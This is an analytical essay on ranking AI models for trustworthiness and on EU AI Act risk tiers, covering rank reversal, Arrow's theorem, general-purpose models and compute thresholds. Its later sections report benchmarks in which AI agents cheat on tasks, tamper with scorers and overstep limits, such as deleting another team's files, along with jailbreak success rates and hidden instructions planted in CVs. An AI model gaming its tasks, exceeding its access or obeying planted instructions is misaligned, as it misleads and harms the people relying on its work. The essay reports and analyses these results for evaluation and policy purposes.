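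D doesn't have to be this bad, since any privacy score below about 57 would put B first. A different decoy could help A. If the new model scored 0 on fairness and matched the worst of the three original models on everything else, A would get 0.688, C 0.600 and B 0.564. A would win despite being the least fair of the original models, because adding an even less fair one would improve A's fairness score relative to the other models.

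In *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004) trace AHP's reversals to the same cause. In their example, two options score 0.477 and 0.523. After they add a third option and rescale, the first two score 0.346 and 0.321, and the third scores 0.333. Adjusting the weights changes the three scores to 0.283, 0.311 and 0.406. The unadjusted calculation therefore reversed the order of the first two options and ranked the third, the best of the three, second.

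They also show that dropping a criterion can reverse a ranking, even if every option scores the same on it. This can happen when criteria are arranged in a tree, but not in a flat list, where all the differences between options grow in the same proportion. In one branch of their example, the two options tie on a sub-criterion that has 60 per cent of the branch's weight. If an analyst deletes it and shares out its weight within the branch, the remaining items in that branch count for two and a half times as much as before, and the option that had trailed by 0.477 to 0.523 leads by 0.51 to 0.49. Assessors who arrange properties in trees, as VDE and Confiance.ai do, could make this error when they remove an item that no longer separates the models.

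The firm can avoid this by going back to its global scales. D then scores 40.5, and the other three models keep their original totals. A firm that has only local scales can keep the ones set by the original three models and let later models score below 0 or above 1. Wedley and Wijnmalen describe a similar approach, in which existing options serve as benchmarks for new ones.

### Leaderboards that count wins

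Many leaderboards avoid scales by using only the order of the models on each test. A common rule is the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. It gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it. In a benchmark, the tests are treated as the voters and the models as the candidates.

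Counting wins makes the result depend on the list in a new way. With each property counted once, the firm's three models have the win rates in the second column. Suppose C's vendor then enters a cheaper version, C-lite, which scores 50 on reliability, 60 on fairness, 85 on privacy and 40 on robustness and is worse than C on all four:

| Model | Win rate among three | Win rate with C-lite |
|---|---|---|
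| A | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| B | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| C | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| C-lite | – | 25.0% |

C moves from second place to first because it beats C-lite on every property, while A beats C-lite only on reliability and robustness. Adding a weaker version of C therefore raises C's rank, whereas in Belton and Gear's example, adding a copy of the leading option lowered that option's rank. A vendor with many versions of one model could gain by entering all of them.

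The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this kind is free of such problems. Given at least two voters and three candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all these conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of rankings
- it always produces a complete and consistent order
- if every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the result
- no single voter always gets their way
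- the order of two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two

The mean win rate fails the last condition. Majority voting on each pair of models meets it, but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum of scores on fixed scales, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores. However, somebody then has to justify the scales and weights.

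Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both problems in real results. They used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, as run on 23 language models under the evaluation framework HELM. The questions on formal logic produced a circle:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
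| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If less time and shorter output are better, a majority vote across accuracy, time and length produces no best model. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every set of three metrics from a list of six and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle among any three models. This means that cycles are easy to find, not that a typical comparison contains one.

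The stability test ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by the average of their ranks on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model and ranked them again. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 switched order. In high school world history, the added model was a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on time by one place but didn't change GPT-3.5's. Claude fell from third overall to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

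Zhang and Hardt had already applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks in 2024, treating tasks as voters, and identified a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the model rankings differ from task to task, the more easily a small change can alter the overall ranking. A trustworthiness evaluation with good coverage includes properties on which models rank differently, as they do on reliability and fairness for the firm, so a leaderboard that combines these properties by rank will tend to be less stable than one that combines twelve tests of much the same ability.

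### Conditions for a stable ranking

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, but real metrics tend to follow patterns. Gordienko and colleagues test for three patterns. Under any one of them, majority voting gives a consistent order that also meets Arrow's other conditions, though the first two guarantee this only when the number of metrics is odd.

- Single-peaked: the models fit on a line so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. Size could provide such a line, if speed favours small models and accuracy peaks at medium or large ones.
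- Group-separable: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The metrics needn't agree on which group is better.
- Nearly unanimous: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

They checked 83 sets of models against many sets of metrics. With three metrics, the results depended heavily on what those metrics measured:

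| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first row is unsurprising because the accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. The last row is closer to a trustworthiness evaluation, where different properties can favour different models, yet about four in five comparisons still gave a consistent order. The share was lower for longer lists, at 58 per cent with nine models and four metrics of any kind.

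These metrics all measure accuracy or efficiency, so the figures can't show how often rankings on fairness, privacy or security would be stable. The nearest evidence comes from a smaller test of six conventional classifiers on 63 data sets, using accuracy and two measures of robustness. Majority voting gave a consistent order on 51 of the 63 data sets, and one classifier beat each of the others on 60 of the 63.

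The firm's table meets the second condition, because C is either the best or the worst on every property and so never ranks between A and B. But with four properties, an even number, majority voting gives no clear order, since A beats B while C ties with both. If the firm merged reliability and robustness, which rank the models identically, it would have three votes and a clear order of C, A, B. Adding a fourth model couldn't change the order of these three, since each vote compares only two models. But majority voting, like any count of wins, doesn't account for the size of the gaps between models.

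When majority voting doesn't produce a complete ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, the tester can report the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group, then choose from it based on the application's requirements.

### Pass marks, tenders and comparative claims

Rank reversal doesn't affect a pass mark on a fixed scale. A fairness floor of 60 rules out A regardless of which other models are available. The AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements also apply to each system separately, so a provider can't meet them by showing that a competitor's system is worse. If a tier leads only to a list of tests and minimum scores, adding model D should therefore have little effect on whether the other models pass.

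The problem returns when a buyer has to choose among the models that pass. Suppose the firm scores each bid relative to the others and has a privacy floor of 50, which only D fails. If it removes D before rescaling the scores, C wins. If it rescales first, B wins with 0.672. Both procedures look reasonable in a tender document, but a losing vendor would have good reason to complain about the second.

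Withdrawing a model can also change the ranking. If C wins the original comparison and its vendor then pulls out, the firm might give the contract to the runner-up, B. But if it reruns the comparison with only A and B, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40 under the same weights. The firm's preferences haven't changed, so it should keep the original scales and choose B.

Adding a model can just as easily change whether a claim comparing a model with its rivals is true. The average privacy score of A, B and C is 80, so B, at 70, is below average. Adding D lowers the average to 62.5, and B's vendor can then advertise above-average privacy without having improved anything. A provider who says its model is at least as safe as comparable models should therefore name them and give the scores. The same caution applies to any legal class defined relative to the most advanced models, because a competitor's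 new release could change a model's class.

A buyer can easily check for reversals by removing each losing model in turn and recalculating the totals. If the winner changes, the buyer should go back to fixed scales, or adjust the weights to the new ranges, before signing anything.

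## General-purpose models under tiers based on intended use

The firm could compare models A, B and C because it knew what it would use them for, which their developers didn't know when they released the models. If A is a general-purpose model, one that can perform many distinct tasks and form part of many systems, one customer may use it to write adverts, another to mark exams and a third to screen job applicants.

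Some critics conclude that general-purpose models defeat use-based tiering. Their argument has four steps:

1. A scheme that sorts by intended use can assign a tier only once somebody has stated a use.
2. A general-purpose model has no particular use when its developer releases it.
3. The model therefore has no tier at release.
4. Without a tier, nobody can say which properties the developer must test, and without a use, nobody can say how much each property should count.

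The firm's figures support the last step. Model A ranked first with 83.75 points under the weights for document search and last with 67.25 under the weights for applicant screening. Its developer would have no good reason to publish either total as the model's overall score.

If the argument is right, regulators have two unattractive options. They could leave a general-purpose model untested until someone finds a use for it, or put it in a high tier because someone might use it for hiring or policing. The second option would put nearly every capable model in a high tier, so the tiers would no longer separate dangerous products from harmless ones.

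### The debate over the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by intended purpose and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of the EU, suggested extending the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. The Council agreed on a version of this in December 2022. A provider could avoid the requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, but the exclusion had to be in good faith and didn't count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

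The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, wanted duties for developers of general-purpose systems. It argued in 2022 that exempting these systems would shift the burden to smaller companies that built products on them. OpenAI told EU officials that year that its model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

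In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer criticised the Council's version of the Act. They argued that a large model nearly always has some conceivable high-risk use, so its developer would have to manage the risks of every such use. They wanted the high-risk duties to depend on the model's actual use instead. A group of researchers including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak took the opposite view in an April 2023 policy brief, arguing that the Act should cover development as well as use. They also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

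In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating applications of AI and leaving foundation models to codes of conduct. The final Act is a compromise. According to the European Parliament's researchers, it regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. Developers of general-purpose models have duties under the Act, which are stricter for systemic-risk models. A tool that screens applicants is high-risk whatever model it runs on.

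### Assigning the tier to the finished system

Defenders of use-based tiering reply that the tier can attach to the deployed system instead of the model, because by the time a tool ranks applicants, somebody has chosen that use. The firm's screening tool is an easy case. It is high-risk because it is intended for recruitment, regardless of what else model A can do.

The reply also protects harmless products built on powerful models. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade group for small developers, asks the European Commission to confirm that a narrow product isn't high-risk merely because of what the model inside it could do. The draft guidelines largely support this already, because the Commission classifies a system by its intended purpose.

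The Act requires the provider to assess the intended use before putting the system on the market, so "at deployment" is slightly inaccurate. The difference matters little for a tool with one purpose. But the provider of a general chatbot has to classify it before customers have decided what to do with it, so the chatbot raises the same problem as the model.

### Companies that repurpose a system

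Article 25 of the Act covers later changes of use. Suppose the firm, instead of building a system, buys a general chatbot that the vendor has classified as not high-risk and tells its recruiters to rank applicants with it. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so the firm becomes its provider under Article 25(1)(c). Articles 9 to 15 then apply to the firm, even if it has written only a prompt.

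The vendor stops being the provider of that particular system, but under Article 25(2) it must cooperate with the firm and supply the necessary information and technical access. The Act doesn't itemise this information. From the requirements, the firm would need at least the following:

| Requirement | What the firm can do itself | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Test the chatbot on past applications | Known failures and the results of earlier safety tests |
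| Data (Article 10) | Check that its test applications resemble real ones | The origin of the training data, how the developer selected it and what it did about bias |
| Logs (Article 12) | Record prompts and rankings | Which version of the model produced each answer |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measure errors and try manipulated CVs | Results of attacks on the model, and notice before it changes |

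The last column matters most for data. The firm can measure whether the chatbot treats groups of applicants differently, but it can't examine training data it has never seen. If it finds bias, it can change the prompt or add a human check, but only the developer can change the model's training.

Developers of general-purpose models also owe documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. The minimum doesn't include bias test results, so a company may receive none. An employer that repurposes a finished chatbot may not be entitled to these documents at all, because it isn't building the model into a system of its own.

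Article 25(2) also exempts a vendor from handing over the documentation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This is fair to a vendor that never wanted its system used that way, and a careful employer would choose another product. But an employer that goes ahead anyway takes on all the provider's duties with very little of the information it needs to meet them.

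According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe has asked the European Commission to specify when deployers who modify a system's intended purpose become responsible as providers. ACT wants an assurance that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning won't unexpectedly make them providers. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The amount of technical work is a poor test of whether a system's purpose has changed, since one sentence in a prompt can turn an office chatbot into a screening tool.

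### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the chatbot wasn't high-risk to begin with. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's May 2026 draft, many general chatbots would be. The paragraph has two conditions:

- The provider's materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
- The materials don't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses.

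If both hold, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" and the system is high-risk. The European Commission says this applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant materials include instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales material and technical documentation. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded uses.

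The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), discusses the rule in connection with products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. It interprets paragraph 12 as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and coherently excludes them. Many providers would find such exclusions hard to make because they advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

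The paragraph also affects who is responsible. If the vendor's chatbot is high-risk from the start, a firm that uses it to rank applicants hasn't changed its purpose, so the vendor remains the provider and the firm has only the lighter duties of a deployer. This helps applicants in one respect, since the vendor is more likely to have access to the model and its test results. But the vendor doesn't know who the applicants are or what the firm tells the chatbot to look for.

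### A general chatbot under the rule

Suppose the vendor builds its chatbot on model A and sells it as help with any office task. Paragraph 12 would probably give these results for different versions of the vendor's materials:

| Materials | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "For any task in any office", with no exclusions | High-risk |
| Terms of service forbid screening applicants, but the sales page shows a manager ranking CVs | High-risk |
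| All materials exclude hiring, but none mentions other high-risk uses | High-risk, because other listed uses remain |
| All materials clearly exclude every listed use, and no example promotes one | Not high-risk |
| The same, but the chatbot still ranks CVs when a user asks | Probably not high-risk |

Annex III has 25 separate points, from marking exams to assessing asylum applications. For an exclusion like the one in the third row, the vendor needs to rule out each of them in terms a customer can understand. "No high-risk uses" would probably be too vague, since the draft calls for concrete descriptions.

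In the last row, the product doesn't match its materials. Paragraph 12 refers to the system's capabilities only to decide whether a use the provider has left open counts as intended. Read literally, it doesn't require the chatbot to refuse.

The draft treats elections differently. Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote, and *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), describes how the Commission applies this to chatbots. A general-purpose system is exempt if it has sufficient safeguards, such as replying that it can't give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about procedures and candidates. Without them, it could fall into the same class as a dedicated tool that recommends parties. The vendor may therefore have to change how its chatbot answers questions about voting, whereas for hiring it could be enough to change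 the sales material. EPD welcomes the rule but finds it "somewhat buried in the drafting", and wants the Commission to say which safeguards are sufficient.

### Whether the rule covers too much

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the draft would put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. BSA, a software industry group, claims in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs together "effectively eliminate the GPAI [general-purpose AI] system category". BSA wants usage policies and contract terms to count as real limits. It also argues that a customer who chooses a general tool for a high-risk use should be the provider under Article 25(1)(c), because vendors often can't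 see or control what customers do.

In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, calls this kind of objection a straw man. Paragraph 12 makes a capable system high-risk only if its provider presents it as able to do anything and doesn't genuinely exclude the high-risk uses. Such a provider could comply for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks those uses. It couldn't sell an unrestricted system without meeting the obligations.

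BSA overstates its case, because a vendor that excludes the listed high-risk uses can still sell a general-purpose system outside the high-risk tier. BSA's point about control is better, but a vendor that advertises CV ranking should be able to foresee that use.

The rule is harder to justify when a vendor has said nothing. Two people who sell a general writing assistant may never have thought about exams or asylum claims, but under paragraph 12 their silence could make the assistant high-risk. If they had to test the firm's four properties separately for all 25 points, they would need 100 sets of results, most of them for uses that no customer had asked about. They would add the exclusions instead. In practice, the rule would make vendors state what their products are not for, and only a few would test a general product for everything.

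The European Commission defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide which uses are intended. The two passages are consistent only if a use that the provider never excluded isn't misuse. The Court of Justice might reject that reading, because the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies.

### Paper exclusions and enforcement

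If most vendors respond with exclusions, the rule's value depends on whether those exclusions change anything. A vendor could remove hiring from its website, add an exclusion to every contract and leave the chatbot unchanged. A clear exclusion might also release the vendor from having to hand over documentation under Article 25(2).

The Council's 2022 text was stricter. Suppose the vendor's usage data show that a tenth of its business customers rank applicants. Under that text's good-faith test, the vendor could no longer rely on its exclusion, because it would have reason to expect misuse. Paragraph 12 has no such test, so the vendor could apparently keep the exclusion as long as its materials were consistent.

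abeldantas argues that vendors can do more than change the wording, because they have already trained their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons. This is mostly right about weapons, but the refusals aren't perfect. In tests published by the security company Gray Swan, attempts to get around the safeguards on chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent with Gemini 4 Neon.

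Hiring uses are much harder to block than weapons uses. Ranking applicants consists of reading, summarising and comparing documents, which an office chatbot has to do routinely. A filter strict enough to stop an employer might also stop a jobseeker who asks which of two drafts of her CV is better. The employer could get around a weaker filter by calling the CVs "profiles". A vendor could still block the obvious requests, which would at least prevent a recruiter from unknowingly using the chatbot in a way the vendor forbids.

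Authorities could easily check the public part of an exclusion by reading the vendor's website and terms of service. Private contracts and sales calls are harder to inspect. An authority might also never check, because a vendor that decides its chatbot isn't on the Annex III list doesn't have to register it.

Testing the product would help. An authority could give the chatbot 100 sets of invented applications, ask it to rank them and count how often it complies. If it complied every time, the vendor would have to explain the purpose of its exclusion. The draft doesn't provide for such a test, though the election examples suggest that the Commission is willing to consider behaviour. The test would also require staff who can run it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that several organisations and researchers have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify frontier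 model developers' claims, including their evaluation results.

The guidelines are still a draft, so the wording of paragraph 12 may change. EPD expected the Commission to finalise them by the end of 2026.

### Properties to test on the model and in the system

Even a perfect rule for classifying chatbots wouldn't settle who should test what. A developer can fill in some columns of the performance matrix before release, without knowing how the model will be used, and each customer can then decide how much weight to give those scores. The fourth step of the argument wrongly assumes that nobody can test a model until they know its use.

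It can fill in the columns whose results would not change with a customer's choices, such as the prompt, the data, the tools the model can use and the people who act on its output.

| Where to test | Properties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on the model | Personal data memorised in training, knowledge of dangerous subjects | Training fixes these, unless a customer retrains the model |
| Only in the deployed system | Fairness to applicants, accuracy of rankings, human oversight, access to documents | These depend on the applicants, the task, the staff and the permissions |
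| Both | Cheating on tasks, robustness, resistance to hidden instructions | The model has a tendency, which prompts and tools can strengthen or weaken |

A single heading can belong in more than one row. For document search, privacy includes what the model memorised in training, which the developer can test, and whether the tool shows an employee a colleague's medical notes, which only the firm can test. If a vendor reports a privacy score of 80 for model A without saying which of these it measured, the firm can't tell what it still has to test.

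### Cheating as a property of the model

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how much models can differ before anyone builds a product on them. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete the task without properly doing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

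The reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models, and these seven show the range. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for Claude and Grok.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
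| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best on the same scenarios. Cheating matters for both of the firm's uses, because a screening agent might rank applicants without reading their whole CVs, and a search agent might report that no document exists after looking in one folder. The firm could rule out the worst models before writing a prompt or deciding which tool to build first.

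The percentages are averages over scenarios, so they can hide a weakness confined to a few of them. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A buyer whose task resembled that one scenario would need to know its separate rate.

It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to more serious work. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. InternetUA mentions research that gives this view some support, published by Anthropic in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. But an agent that cheats in 8 per cent of the scenarios won't necessarily cheat on 8 per cent of job applications.

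A customer's instructions can also change how often a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without any instruction against cheating, 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. Stricter prompts cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt. In four models, a prompt against cheating led to more of it.

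A firm therefore shouldn't rely on the tracker alone or assume that a good prompt will fix a bad model. It could use the published figures to choose two or three candidates, then retest them with its own prompt and tools. Using the published figures first saves money because a thousand customers don't each have to repeat the same 25 scenarios.

### Fairness as a property of the deployed system

Fairness in screening is different because it depends largely on what the firm does with the model's output. Suppose the chatbot scores applicants, and the firm interviews everyone above a cut-off. Two groups each contain 100 equally qualified people, but the chatbot scores one group slightly lower on average. The firm wants the groups' interview rates to differ by no more than five percentage points.

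| Cut-off | Interviewed from group 1 | Interviewed from group 2 | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98 | 96 | 2 points | Pass |
| Strict | 50 | 38 | 12 points | Fail |

Both rows use the same model and applicants. With the lenient cut-off, almost everyone gets through, so the lower scores rarely matter. The strict cut-off falls where many applicants' scores are close together, so group 2 loses far more interviews because of the same bias. The developer can't calculate either gap before release because it doesn't know how many people the firm wants to interview.

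The firm might also tell the chatbot to prefer candidates without career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers even if the model had no bias of its own. Recruiters might override the ranking more often for some groups than for others. A test of the model alone would miss both problems.

Model-level tests of bias can still be useful. A developer could change only the name on a CV and measure how much the score moves. A large difference would be a good reason to avoid the model, but a small one wouldn't show that the finished tool was fair, so the firm would still have to run its own test.

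### How much of the argument succeeds

Use-based tiers can work for some uses of general-purpose models. The firm's screening tool has a use, a tier and a list of requirements, and the firm can choose weights for it, no matter how general the model is. A general chatbot is harder to classify, but the Commission could improve paragraph 12 by checking what the product does as well as what the vendor writes about it.

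Nobody can reach a complete verdict on a general-purpose model before release, because some of the required scores don't exist yet and how much each score counts depends on the use. A tier based on use also applies too late to require the tests that should be run on the model itself. It places duties on the provider of the finished system, which may be an employer that can't access the training data or retrain the model. Article 25 can make the vendor share what it knows, unless the vendor has excluded high-risk uses, but the vendor can't share results from tests that the developer never ran. Some other rule has to require those tests, and it can't depend on a use that nobody has chosen yet.

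## Tiers based on capability and training compute

The EU AI Act has a second set of tiers, which applies to general-purpose models rather than finished systems and can require tests before anyone has chosen a use for a model. These tiers are based on what a model can do, but in practice they depend mostly on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

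| Class | Usual test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | Meets neither test below | None in this part of the Act |
| General-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Systemic-risk model | A general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or one the Commission designates | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

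The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the lower figure, which is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below 10²³ can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The higher figure is in the Act itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the duties in the middle row, which are mostly paperwork. None of them requires a particular safety test, so developers must evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities only if it is in the last row.

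### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they have to estimate the total before the main training run starts. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't remove a model from the class because it has safeguards, just as it doesn't take a screening tool off the high-risk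 list because a recruiter approves every decision.

The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum on any of them that would be enough for designation. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP therefore can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate it.

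### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The extra duties are in Article 55, and they have applied since August 2025. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office
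- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The article doesn't name the dangerous capabilities to test for. Developers can instead follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- helping people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
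- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- helping people to carry out cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, so the Code in effect creates further tiers within the systemic-risk class. They must send the AI Office a framework explaining their approach and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

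The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the Code requires a developer to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These are process requirements, so a company could meet them all even if its model is dangerous.

The term "standardised" is optimistic for now, because as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't yet asked the standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act.

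The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size can probably check developers' reports and repeat selected tests, but not every evaluation of every new model.

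### The two sets of duties compared

The high-risk rules and Article 55 overlap less than their headings suggest:

| Property or risk | High-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | Systemic-risk models (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the intended use | Yes | No |
| Bias in the data | Yes | Only if it amounts to a systemic risk |
| Human oversight of decisions | Yes | No |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs | Yes | Yes |
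| Theft of the model | Partly | Yes |
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Not normally | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not normally | Yes |
| Gaps in outcomes between groups | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| Privacy as a property of its own | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |

Both regimes require cybersecurity, but against different attacks. The main risk for the screening tool is that an applicant hides instructions in a CV, while a systemic-risk model must also be protected from thieves who would copy it and remove its safeguards. A firm would therefore learn little about the risk from manipulated CVs by reading that a developer's model had passed a cybersecurity evaluation.

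The last two rows concern the properties that matter most in the firm's example. A careful provider of the screening tool would examine both anyway, but document search isn't high-risk. The model behind the search tool could have passed every test for weapons and cyberattacks without anyone checking whether the tool reveals a colleague's medical notes.

### A class defined by the best models

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because this definition depends on what other models can do, a new release can change which models meet it.

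Suppose the Commission treated a model as one of the most advanced if it scored within 10 points of the leader on a capability test. Model A scores 80 and the leader scores 85, so Model A qualifies. A competitor then releases a model that scores 95. Model A's capabilities haven't changed, but it is now 15 points behind the leader and no longer qualifies. It would still qualify under a fixed threshold of 75.

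The European Commission states in its guidelines that the definition doesn't refer to a fixed level of capabilities, and that the level will change as models improve and risks evolve. But the procedure makes it hard for an existing model to leave the tier. A developer presents its arguments "with its notification", and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. Under Article 52, a developer can request a later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model, six months have passed, and the developer has new reasons.

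Articles 51 and 52 therefore provide no explicit way to remove the classification of a model that met the compute threshold when better models appear. They also don't state that the classification is permanent, so a developer could argue that its duties end once the model no longer meets the definition. The Commission would probably reply that the compute presumption still applies, and only the Court of Justice could settle the dispute.

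Reassessment is more clearly possible for designated models. A developer could cite a competitor's better model as a new reason for it, and the Commission could agree because Annex XIII refers to state-of-the-art thresholds.

The procedure can also treat identical models differently depending on when their developers notify the Commission. If A's developer notified it in 2026, A would probably stay in the class. A developer that trained an identical model in 2029 could argue in its notification that the model was far behind the leading models. If the Commission agreed, A would need systemic-risk evaluations and the later model wouldn't.

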